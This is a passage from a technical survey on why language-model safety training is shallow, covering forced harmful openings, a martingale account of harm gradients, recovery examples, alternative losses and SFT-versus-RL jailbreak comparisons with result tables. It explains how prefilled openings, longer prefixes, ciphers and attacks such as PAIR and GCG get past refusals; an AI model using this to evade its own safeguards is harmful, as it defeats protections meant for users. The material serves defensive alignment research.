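The retrained model in this comparison also received extra plain refusals, which may account for some of its improvement. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of data separately in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B Chat on plain refusals and another, with the same loss, on recovery examples, which place the same refusals after harmful openings. Most attacks that forced a harmful opening still worked on the first copy, while the second blocked the great majority. Only the text in front of the refusals differed, so the improvement came from the data.

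### An explanation from the objective

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that the objective makes shallow alignment unavoidable. His paper is purely theoretical. It fixes a prompt, gives each complete reply $y$ a harm score between 0 and 1, and studies a model that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}].$$

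Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. The average of $h_t$ over the model's possible choices for token $t$, weighted by their probabilities, equals $h_{t-1}$, so the sequence is a martingale. Suppose a model complies with a request 30% of the time, its first token settles whether it complies, and harm is 1 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. Then $h_0=0.3$, and $h_1$ is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, which again averages 0.3. After the first token, $h_t$ stays constant for the rest of the reply.

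Young's main theorem splits the gradient of expected harm by position:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t\mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The proof starts from the policy gradient, which multiplies a reply's harm by the gradient of its log-probability. That log-probability is a sum over tokens. In the term for position $t$, the expected harm given the earlier tokens is a constant and drops out, and later changes in expected harm average to zero, leaving only the change caused by the token $y_t$.

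For a choice between tokens $a$ and $b$, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and expected harms $h_a$ and $h_b$, the gradient on the logit of $a$ is $p(1-p)(h_a-h_b)$. In the example, this is $0.3\times0.7\times1=0.21$ at the first token of the reply. At the twentieth token, every option leads to the same harm, so the gradient is zero.

Young defines the harm horizon as the last position that can affect harm. If the first $k$ tokens fix the harm score, no later position contributes to the gradient. He also proves a softer version, in which the squared size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most $\bar F I_t$, where $I_t$ is the average variance of $h_t$ given the earlier tokens and $\bar F$ limits how sensitive the predictions are to the weights. For small $\lambda$ and separate parameters at each position, the divergence from the base model is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. That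 would produce the profile that Qi and colleagues measured.

The theorem holds exactly only if the harm of every possible reply, even an unlikely one, depends only on its first $k$ tokens, because a language model gives every token some probability. A reply that opens harmfully and then refuses would have to count as just as harmful as one that opens the same way and goes on to give the instructions. If the harm score is lower for the reply that stops, the condition fails, and the gradient on later tokens is small instead of zero.

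The gradient that trains a model to turn back after a harmful opening can be very small. Suppose a model opens harmfully with probability 0.001 and then turns back with probability 0.01. The gradient on the opening is about 0.001, and the gradient on turning back is about 0.00001. If training supplied the harmful opening every time, the second gradient would be about 0.01, a thousand times larger. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues found that reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with whole replies, seldom correcting those the model rarely writes.

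A real transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can change predictions at the fiftieth. Young proves that such changes have no correlation with expected harm beyond the horizon, but this would be true of any change, because expected harm is constant there. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the changes help a model recover. Young predicts that they don't, and proposes measuring whether they do.

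There is some evidence that safety training has a useful effect beyond the first few tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model at each step of a reply and penalized the tokens that the base model favored, in proportion to the difference. With no further training, this cut the attack success rate of a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the two models had made identical predictions after the opening, the penalty would have been zero. But four tokens may fall within the harm horizon, so the result counts more against the strictest reading of the theory than against the softer one.

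The argument also fits RLHF better than DPO. The theorem averages over replies that the model writes, but DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer from the dataset. If that answer is harmful, DPO trains on every token in it, conditioned on the harmful tokens before it. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the DPO loss and the preference pairs but ordered the pairs from easy to hard and replaced the reference model after each of three stages. Compared with ordinary DPO, this lowered the average ASR over five attacks by 16.5 percentage points and extended the safety training's effect beyond the first few tokens. Replacing the reference model changes the objective, so the result doesn't prove the data view right, but it does suggest that standard preference losses don't inevitably produce shallow safety training.

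### The cost of making recovery likely

Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover. Let $Q$ be a distribution of harmful openings and $R$ a set of tokens that begin a refusal. The new term is

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_t\in R\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes it weaker at later positions. Beyond the harm horizon, the best prediction for a given opening minimises $\beta\,(1-P(R))$ plus the divergence from the base model, with $\beta=\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. If the base model starts a refusal with probability $p_0$, the solution multiplies the probability of every token in $R$ by $e^{\beta}$ and rescales:

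$$P^*(R)=\frac{p_0e^{\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=(1-p_0)+p_0e^{\beta},\qquad \text{KL cost}=\beta P^*(R)-\log Z.$$

The penalty adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of recovery. With $p_0=0.01$ and $\beta=5$, $p_0e^{\beta}$ is 1.48 and $Z$ is 2.47. The recovery probability is then 0.60, and the KL divergence is $5\times0.60-0.91$, or about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Recovery requires a larger penalty when the base model would almost never recover on its own. If $p_0$ is one in a million, reaching a recovery probability of one half takes a $\beta$ of 13.8 and a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from the base model. If $p_0$ is zero, no finite penalty works. The discount also weakens the penalty later in the reply. With $\mu=5$ and $\gamma=0.95$, $\beta$ falls to 0.4 by the fiftieth token, which raises a recovery probability of 0.01 only to 0.015. An attacker could therefore get around the penalty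 by supplying a longer opening.

Real values of $p_0$ may be well below 0.01. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers and looked for a refusal in the next 50. The model refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. If each token had the same independent chance of starting a refusal, that chance would be around 0.0001. A $\beta$ of 5 would raise it to 0.015, which would produce a refusal within 50 tokens about half the time. A version of Gemma trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time. Tokens are not independent, so this calculation gives only a rough idea of how strong the training was.

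The formula makes two simplifications. It treats the model's predictions after different openings as independent, although the network's shared weights link them. It also gives each opening the same weight in the penalty as in the KL term, whereas the full objective averages the penalty over $Q$ and the KL term over the model's own replies. An opening that is 1,000 times more common in $Q$ than in those replies therefore has an effective $\beta$ 1,000 times larger. The 2.1 nats may overstate the obstacle, and the harder problem may be getting the network to generalise from the openings in $Q$ to others.

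### What the training text leaves out

One explanation lies in how people write the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that a person asked to write a good refusal wouldn't begin with two sentences of harmful instructions. SFT data therefore lacks replies that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Such replies also become rare in RLHF as soon as the model learns to open with a refusal.

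Preference data may also be biased towards the beginning of a reply. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025; a different Qi) trained reward models on preference datasets with the responses cut short. On one dataset of 80,000 pairs, a reward model trained on full responses picked the better response in a standard benchmark 75.85% of the time, compared with 76.35% for one trained on the first 40% of each response and 69.92% for one trained on the first quarter. On the benchmark's safety questions, the model trained on the first quarter was almost as accurate as the one trained on full responses (80.3% against 82.2%).

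Models trained with DPO on the shortened pairs did about as well as models trained on the full pairs, as long as at least 40% of each response remained. The pattern also held for responses written by people, so it isn't just a product of machine-written text. The researchers say they have no theory of why it occurs.

These results show that the early part of a response is often enough to tell which response people prefer. The later part may still be informative, because both parts may carry the same information. The scale also differs, since forty per cent of a long answer can be hundreds of tokens, while most of the damage from a forced opening comes within the first five.

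Faulty labels can also keep harmful text out of training. Kumar and colleagues had a language model check two popular safety datasets. It judged 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF to be safe. DPO on such pairs rarely shows the model a harmful answer, so it has little chance to lower the probability of continuing one.

### The pretrained model's habit of continuing

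Lyu and colleagues trace shallow alignment to pretraining. They use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. A base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun one, so it learns very little from the later tokens of the refusals it is trained on.

The theorem covers both SFT and DPO. It assumes that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$, in both refusals and harmful answers. The matrix of derivatives of the next-token probabilities with respect to the logits then has a norm below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. At $\epsilon=0.01$ this bound is 0.14, so the late tokens contribute little gradient. The proof then shows that over a fixed number of training steps, the model's predictions at late positions stay near those of the base model.

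Two of the conditions limit what follows from this. The proof caps the learning rate so that the weights can move only a limited distance in total, which assumes part of the conclusion and doesn't settle what happens with longer training. The theorem also assumes near-certain predictions, but when Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the values rose sharply after the first few tokens and levelled off near 0.5. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the theorem bounds the norm by 1, which is true of any prediction, so the theorem is uninformative there. The researchers present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption.

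The softer version is plausible because a model can be unsure of the next word and still be nearly certain to continue refusing. In Young's terms, its expected harm would then hardly change, whichever word came next. On this reading, the two accounts fit together. Pretraining makes a reply likely to continue as it began, which puts the harm horizon early, and an objective that depends on harm then gives little gradient beyond that horizon. The experiment in which a stock apology made an untrained model safe is better evidence that replies tend to continue as they began than the theorem is.

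Bach and colleagues give a related explanation, in which gradients weaken at later positions because later tokens depend on longer chains of context. To find where learning is incomplete, they count base-favored tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the chat model. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth. The count is weak evidence of incomplete learning. Because probabilities add up to one, any two models whose probabilities differ must have some tokens of this kind, and the count was lower at the later positions, where training was supposedly weakest. Most of the tokens counted were also punctuation and formatting.

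### One repair with two descriptions

Young concludes that deep alignment needs "objective modification, not better optimization or more data". As worded, that conflicts with the experiments on recovery examples, in which the ordinary SFT loss and 256 sets of new text were enough to block most forced openings. The conflict is mainly one of description, because a developer computing Young's penalty has to draw harmful openings from $Q$ and train on what should follow them, and Qi's recovery examples are openings of that kind, stored in a dataset. As with other penalties that amount to extra examples, the method can accurately be described as a change to the objective or to the data.

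Neither version works without the openings. If $Q$ contained only the model's own replies to plain harmful requests, nearly all would already be refusals, and the penalty would have almost nothing to correct. If $k$ were always zero, Qi's examples would be plain refusals, which left most forced openings working in Lyu's comparison.

The loss still affects how quickly a model learns from an opening. If recovery has probability $p$, the gradient on its logit is $p(1-p)$ under Young's penalty and $1-p$ under the SFT loss. When recovery is rare, say $p=0.01$, these are 0.0099 and 0.99, so with equal weights the SFT gradient is 100 times larger.

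A third method also relies on harmful openings. Bach and colleagues turned their penalty on base-favored tokens into a training loss and applied it inside 330 harmful answers. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the loss cut the attack success rate of forced openings from 23.0% to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for recovery examples. It also cut the rate from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

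Models are vulnerable to forced openings more because their training text lacks harmful openings than because of the form of the loss. In RLHF, the objective is also partly responsible, because training on a model's own replies makes harmful openings disappear from that text. Whether a new loss could extend refusal past the first few tokens using only ordinary refusals is a separate question, and answering it requires experiments that hold the text fixed.

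### Attacks that survive deeper refusal

Recovery training moves the point of failure further into the reply but does not remove it. The Gemma model that Zhang and colleagues tested still failed to refuse about half the time after 500 harmful tokens. Its over-refusal rate did not rise (12.8%, compared with 14.0% before). Newer models had the same weakness in late 2025. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss refused less than 10% of the time after 25 harmful tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100.

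Zhang and colleagues restored refusal without further training by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model could still refuse, but doing so depended on a cue that normally comes only at the start of a reply. This fits the data explanation well, because refusals in ordinary training data come directly after that marker.

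Harmful text can also appear later in a reply, after a refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues found that models trained to recover from harmful openings were much worse at resisting harmful text in this later position. Training on harmful text at varied positions closed most of the gap, though on Gemma 2 it gave somewhat weaker protection against forced openings. The models thus improved mostly against attacks fairly similar to their training examples, as people who blame the objective would predict, although the improvement against GCG is an exception.

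Some methods reduce the weakness without targeting it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a defence designed for attacks through the prompt lowered the average attack success rate of forced openings from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but on Llama 3 8B the rate stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request and commits to a decision before it replies. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the effect faded after that. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the change. The critical tokens had moved later in the output, where someone who controls the output could still change them.

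Recovery examples help less against attacks that hide the harm. Qi and colleagues did not test personas, translations or ciphers. A reply in a cipher that appears in none of the training refusals may contain nothing the model has learned to recover from, however many plain-English recoveries it was trained on.

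## Changing the loss while the data stay fixed

It is hard to change the loss without also changing the text the model trains on, because SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning use different replies to the same prompts. Most comparisons of losses therefore fix the prompts but not the replies. A few are close enough to controlled tests to show roughly how much the loss matters.

### Separate terms for refusals and harmful answers

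Zhao and colleagues criticised DPO because its gradient can fade while refusals are still rare, and they designed two losses to replace it, DOOR and W-DOOR. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with SFT, DPO, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and both new losses, with and without recovery examples.

NPO is a penalty on harmful answers. It keeps the part of DPO that concerns the rejected response $y_l$ and drops the preferred one:

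$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$. This weight is 1 at the start, when the model equals the reference model, and shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.5$, it is 0.013 once the answer is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. Simply minimising $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ keeps the weight at 1, so training goes on changing the model long after the answer's probability has become negligible, which can damage other abilities. NPO avoids that, but it gives the model no example of what to write instead. The lost probability can go to a refusal, to nonsense or to a different harmful answer.

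DOOR combines the NPO penalty with an SFT term on refusals. These terms weaken separately, unlike the two halves of DPO's update, which share one weight. The push towards refusing therefore stays strong as long as refusals are rare. DOOR also trains on refusals placed after partial harmful answers, as in Qi's recovery examples.

W-DOOR changes how much each token of the refusal counts. If $r$ is the refusal and $k$ is the number of harmful tokens before it, the SFT term becomes

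$$-\sum_t w_t\,\log\pi_\theta\big(r_t\mid x,\,y_{l,\le k},\,r_{<t}\big),$$

where a reward gives larger weights $w_t$ to the tokens that matter most for refusing. Suppose three tokens of a 50-token refusal carry the decision and the rest are polite filler. With equal weights, the three make up 6% of the total weight. Giving each of them a weight of 10 raises that to 39%. A developer can't get the same effect by copying examples, because a copy repeats the filler too.

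Zhao and colleagues report that their approach made models considerably more robust to forced openings, optimised suffixes and multi-turn attacks, and that the token weights helped further. The token-weight result is better evidence that the objective matters, since the weights can change while the refusals and harmful answers stay the same. If the reward comes from another trained model, though, that model's training data also have some influence. DOOR's advantage over ordinary DPO is harder to attribute because DOOR also uses recovery examples. Qi and colleagues had already blocked most forced openings with recovery examples and a plain SFT loss, so the data probably account for more of the improvement against that attack than the loss does.

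The results call for some caution because the training set was small and the team built its attacks on the model before the new training. An optimised suffix can stop working on a retrained model just because the weights have changed, and an attacker who searched again might find one that works.

### SFT and DPO with different amounts of data

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, varied both the loss and the data in one experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with either SFT or DPO on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless requests. To build the harmful half of each training set, they disguised $N$ requests with each of eight jailbreak methods and filled the remaining places with plain harmful requests. That half therefore contained 80 disguised prompts at $N=10$ and 1,280 at $N=160$. They tested the models on 60 new requests disguised by the same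 methods.

These are average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Trigger removal, the team's own attack, rewords a request to avoid the words that set off a refusal.

| Attack | Loss | Before training | $N=10$ | $N=40$ | $N=160$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | SFT | 0.744 | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | DPO | 0.744 | 0.419 | 0.167 | 0.000 |
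| GCG suffix | SFT | 0.308 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| GCG suffix | DPO | 0.308 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Trigger removal | SFT | 0.677 | 0.375 | 0.194 | 0.031 |
| Trigger removal | DPO | 0.677 | 0.450 | 0.369 | 0.213 |

The loss hardly affects the results for GCG. It matters a great deal for PAIR when disguised examples are scarce, but not at all when there are plenty. Trigger removal is the most informative case because no model's score quite reaches zero. Starting from DPO with $N=10$, switching to SFT lowers the score by 0.075, and raising $N$ to 160 lowers it by 0.237. Doing both lowers it by 0.419, which is 0.107 more than the two separate effects combined. The data have a larger effect than the loss over this range, but adding data lowers the score more under SFT than under DPO.

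Part of SFT's advantage at $N=160$ comes from caution. The SFT model handled 88.1% of harmless requests correctly, compared with 98.3% for the DPO model. At $N=80$ that gap was much smaller (96.3% for SFT and 98.4% for DPO), and SFT still did better against trigger removal, scoring 0.163 to DPO's 0.285 (lower is better).

A bigger problem is that the two losses taught different behaviors. Pan and colleagues trained the SFT model to label each request as safe or unsafe, and the DPO model to prefer a written refusal to a written harmful answer. The labels are short and their wording is fixed, so a model might learn them from fewer examples whatever the loss. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about the effect of the number of examples, which was varied while the loss and target stayed fixed, than about the difference between SFT and DPO.

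It also leaves out a comparison with models trained on plain harmful requests alone. The "before training" scores are identical for the two losses, so they apparently come from the original model. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether either loss helps against disguises that are completely absent from the data.

### Supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more careful comparisons between online reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own replies, and other methods in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They first gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct a short round of SFT to teach it to write out its reasoning before answering. From that checkpoint they continued with SFT, DPO or RL on the same 2,000 prompts, and matched the amount of computation. The SFT model imitated eight replies per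 prompt from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to match the eight that the RL model wrote itself. The DPO version included an SFT term on the preferred response.

They repeated each run with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the data, to compare each method's full trade-off between safety and over-refusal instead of single models. Averaged over four attacks, RL with reasoning had the best trade-off, and RL without reasoning also did better than SFT with reasoning. In models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, PAIR succeeded on about 6% of requests after RL and 27% after SFT, counting only replies in which the model finished its reasoning properly.

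GCG produced a smaller and less clear-cut gap. Kim and colleagues aimed the suffix at the start of the reasoning, which often made the RL model skip the marker that should end its reasoning. The marker appeared in 69% of the RL model's replies and 92% of the SFT model's. The RL model was still safer whether or not the marker appeared, and the overall attack success rate was about 10% for RL and 18% for SFT. When the team removed the reasoning from RL, SFT with reasoning became the safer model under GCG. So the ranking of SFT and RL can depend on the attack and on whether the model reasons first.

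These runs used the same prompts but different replies. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the RL models became safer (and refused more), while the safety of the SFT and DPO models changed little. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed replies teach a model less than exploration under a reward. Unsafe replies in the SFT data could also explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't always answer harmful requests safely, and the team did not require safe answers in the first round of SFT. If the later SFT data also included unsafe answers, adding harmful prompts would have added more unsafe answers. Training a new SFT model on replies saved from the RL run would show how much of the difference comes from the replies.

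The RL results also depended on the choice of prompts, more than on the form of the reward. When the team trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward, the model soon learned to refuse everything, and its replies became very short. Adding harmless prompts prevented this, and adding harmless prompts that look harmful reduced over-refusal further without making the model less safe. Replacing the separate safety reward with a general-purpose reward model left the trade-off nearly the same, although it gave the developers a narrower range to choose from.

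One other result concerns training settings rather than the loss or the data. A longer first round of SFT, with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the examples, led to a worse trade-off after RL. Kim and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the model's replies, which left RL with fewer alternatives to try.

#### How the gap compares with the effect of the dataset

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested several safety datasets as well as several losses on two models that reason before answering, so the size of the RL advantage can be compared with the effect of changing the dataset. CPO (contrastive pivot optimisation) is a preference loss. AttaQ measures how harmless a model's answers to adversarial questions are, and AIR-Bench measures how often the model refuses prohibited requests. Higher scores are safer on both.

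| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B: AttaQ | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3 8B: AttaQ | Qwen3 8B: AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

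Changing the loss on one dataset moved AttaQ scores by 0.02 to 0.04 and AIR-Bench scores by at most 0.12, while changing the dataset under SFT moved them by as much as 0.39 and 0.34. Jia and colleagues present the study as a case for RL, and RL did have the highest safety scores on both models. The smaller model also kept more of its reasoning ability under RL, scoring 49.7% on a set of hard science questions compared with 47.5% after SFT on STAR-1. But switching from SafeChain to STAR-1 would have improved safety far more than switching from SFT on STAR-1 to RL.

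This comparison of effect sizes depends on which datasets and losses the researchers included. One bad dataset makes the data look important, and one bad loss would do the same for the loss. The SFT runs also made five passes through STAR-1 but only one through the other two datasets, so some of the difference may come from the length of training. The RL runs, meanwhile, used a reward model trained on preference data that the SFT runs never used.

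The starting model can matter as much as the loss or the data. The same SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 on the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, which descends from DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.02 on IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview. Granite started with the higher score but finished with the lower one. Jia and colleagues suspect that STAR-1 suits the DeepSeek-based model because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the dataset's responses.

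#### Lower attack success or more refusal?

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a rare two-by-two comparison of training method and harmless data in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, although they designed it to study over-refusal. They took a version of Llama 3 8B already modified to comply with harmful requests and trained it on one set of harmful requests, using either SFT or RL. They combined these requests with either about 22,000 general harmless instructions or 248 "matched" ones, made by removing the harm from the harmful requests and keeping the rest of the wording.

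The first column of results below gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests. The other two give the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | ASR | Refused: harmless lookalikes | Refused: school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 10% | 0% |
| SFT, general instructions | 1.4% | 96% | 95.8% |
| SFT, matched requests | 8.0% | 56% | 1.0% |
| RL, general instructions | 8.2% | 67% | 0% |
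| RL, matched requests | 25.3% | 18% | 0% |

SFT on general instructions gave by far the lowest ASR, but that model also refused nearly every mathematics problem, so its low ASR shows only that it had stopped answering. Switching from SFT to RL raised the ASR by 7 points with the general instructions and by 17 with the matched requests. Switching from general instructions to matched requests raised it by almost exactly the same amounts, 7 points under SFT and 17 under RL. Both changes also greatly reduced over-refusal. In this experiment the loss and the harmless data had about equal effects on ASR, and much of each effect came from moving the model from refusing too much towards refusing too little.

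Xue and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it lacked phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This could make RL look worse than it is. SFT teaches the model to reproduce refusals, but the RL reward depends on whether a reply is harmful, so a model can earn the reward with a safe reply that contains no such phrase.

These requests were also plain, and Jia's team did not test targeted attacks either, which may hide differences between losses. The ablation in *RAPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to assess risks, shows how. After its SFT stage, the attack success rate was 1% on JailbreakBench and 36.1% on the more complex attacks in WildJailbreak. Adding an RL stage reduced these to 0% and 15.8%. Testing on JailbreakBench alone would have missed most of this improvement. However, the second model had been through both stages, so the 20-point drop on WildJailbreak includes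 the effect of extra training as well as that of the objective.

### How safety wears off under different losses

Developers also fine-tune models that already refuse, for purposes unrelated to safety, and even harmless data can weaken refusal. *Objective Matters* compares six objectives for such fine-tuning, with the same learning rate, token budget and small set of trainable weights. Two are SFT and DPO. Another is SFT with a KL term. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds to SFT a term that separates preferred from rejected responses. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control marker, such as one meaning "safe", before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when told to.

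The paper's main conclusion is that the objective hardly affects jailbreak susceptibility after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of fine-tuning but becomes a primary influence from about 200,000 tokens. It describes SFT and DPO as the objectives under which susceptibility grows fastest, and ORPO and the KL term as good protection. The average attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give that description only partial support. They cover five jailbreaks and all the training budgets, with 95% confidence intervals:

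| Objective | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |
| SFT with KL term | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 11.0 ± 1.7% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | 11.7 ± 1.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.8% |
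| Inoculation | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 12.4 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |

All six intervals overlap on engineering, law and cybersecurity. The objectives separate only on mathematics, where SFT has the second-lowest rate and the KL version the highest. If the errors are independent, ORPO's rate is 1.7 ± 1.6 points lower than SFT's, and the KL version's is 3.0 ± 2.0 points higher than SFT's.

Averaging over budgets can't explain the KL result, although it could hide a difference that appears only late in training. If two objectives start with equal rates and one rises more slowly, its average must also be lower. The claim about slower growth may hold for the persona attack, which the paper plots separately, but not for the five attacks together. The KL coefficient was also only 0.001, and the printed loss subtracts the KL term. If the code did the same, training would reward drift from the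 reference model.

ORPO's low attack success rate may reflect slower learning rather than better protection. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems and had an attack success rate of 8.7%. The inoculated model solved 73.5% and had a rate of 9.3%. A model that learns the new task more slowly may also lose its refusal behavior more slowly, so a fair comparison would stop each run at the same accuracy.

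The data did not stay strictly fixed either. The preference pairs for DPO and ORPO included unsafe responses as examples to reject, which gave those models some safety training that the SFT model lacked. Inoculation rewrote half the prompts, and the conditional model received its control marker during testing as well as training. Only SFT and its KL version trained on identical text, and adding the KL term was associated with a higher attack success rate on mathematics and no clear difference elsewhere.

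All six runs began from a model that Meta had already trained to refuse, so they measure how quickly safety wears off, not how well a loss teaches it. A loss that keeps a model close to its starting point should preserve existing refusals, but it would make refusals harder to teach to a model that hasn't learned them yet.

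## The KL term and the form of the safety penalty

Wei and colleagues blamed the KL term in InstructGPT's objective for holding the model near its earlier, less safe behavior. How strongly the term does this depends on the reward, and the best solution to the RLHF objective makes the dependence exact. That solution, the starting point for DPO, is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Solving it for the reward and putting the result into the objective gives

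$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

### When the KL term preserves a harmful answer

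Suppose the reference model answers a request harmfully with probability 0.3 and safely otherwise, and the reward model scores the safe answer $\Delta$ higher than the harmful one. The best policy then answers harmfully with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}.$$

| How the reward model sees the prompt | $\Delta$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.055 |
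| Partly recognises it | 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| Sees no difference | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Slightly prefers the harmful answer | −0.2 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

On a plain request, the stronger KL term leaves about 2,800 times as much harmful behavior as the weaker one, which supports Wei's complaint. But if a disguise hides the harm from the reward model completely, the harmful share stays at 0.3 for every $\beta$. If the disguise makes the harmful answer score slightly higher than the harmless one, weakening the KL term nearly doubles the harmful share, because the term limits how far the model follows the mistaken reward. The effect of the KL term's strength therefore depends on the reward model's coverage. A developer who lowers $\beta$ relies more on the reward model's scores, and their accuracy on unusual prompts depends largely on the reward model's training data.

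The KL term contributes most to jailbreak susceptibility on prompts where the reference model nearly always complies. If the reference model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.999 and $\Delta$ is 1, the best policy complies 4% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta=0.5$. A forced opening can make the reference model this likely to comply.

These figures assume that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a refusal learned on a plain request may carry over to a disguised one, even where the reward model wouldn't detect the harm.

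### A safer reference for harmful prompts

The remedy that Su and colleagues proposed after their theorem on jailbreaks changes only the KL term. Their method, E-RLHF, compares the trained model's answer to a harmful prompt $x$ with the reference model's answer to a safer version $x_s$. In the main experiment, $x_s$ is the same prompt with a sentence in front of it asking for an ethical response. The trained model still sees the original prompt. The best policy becomes

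$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

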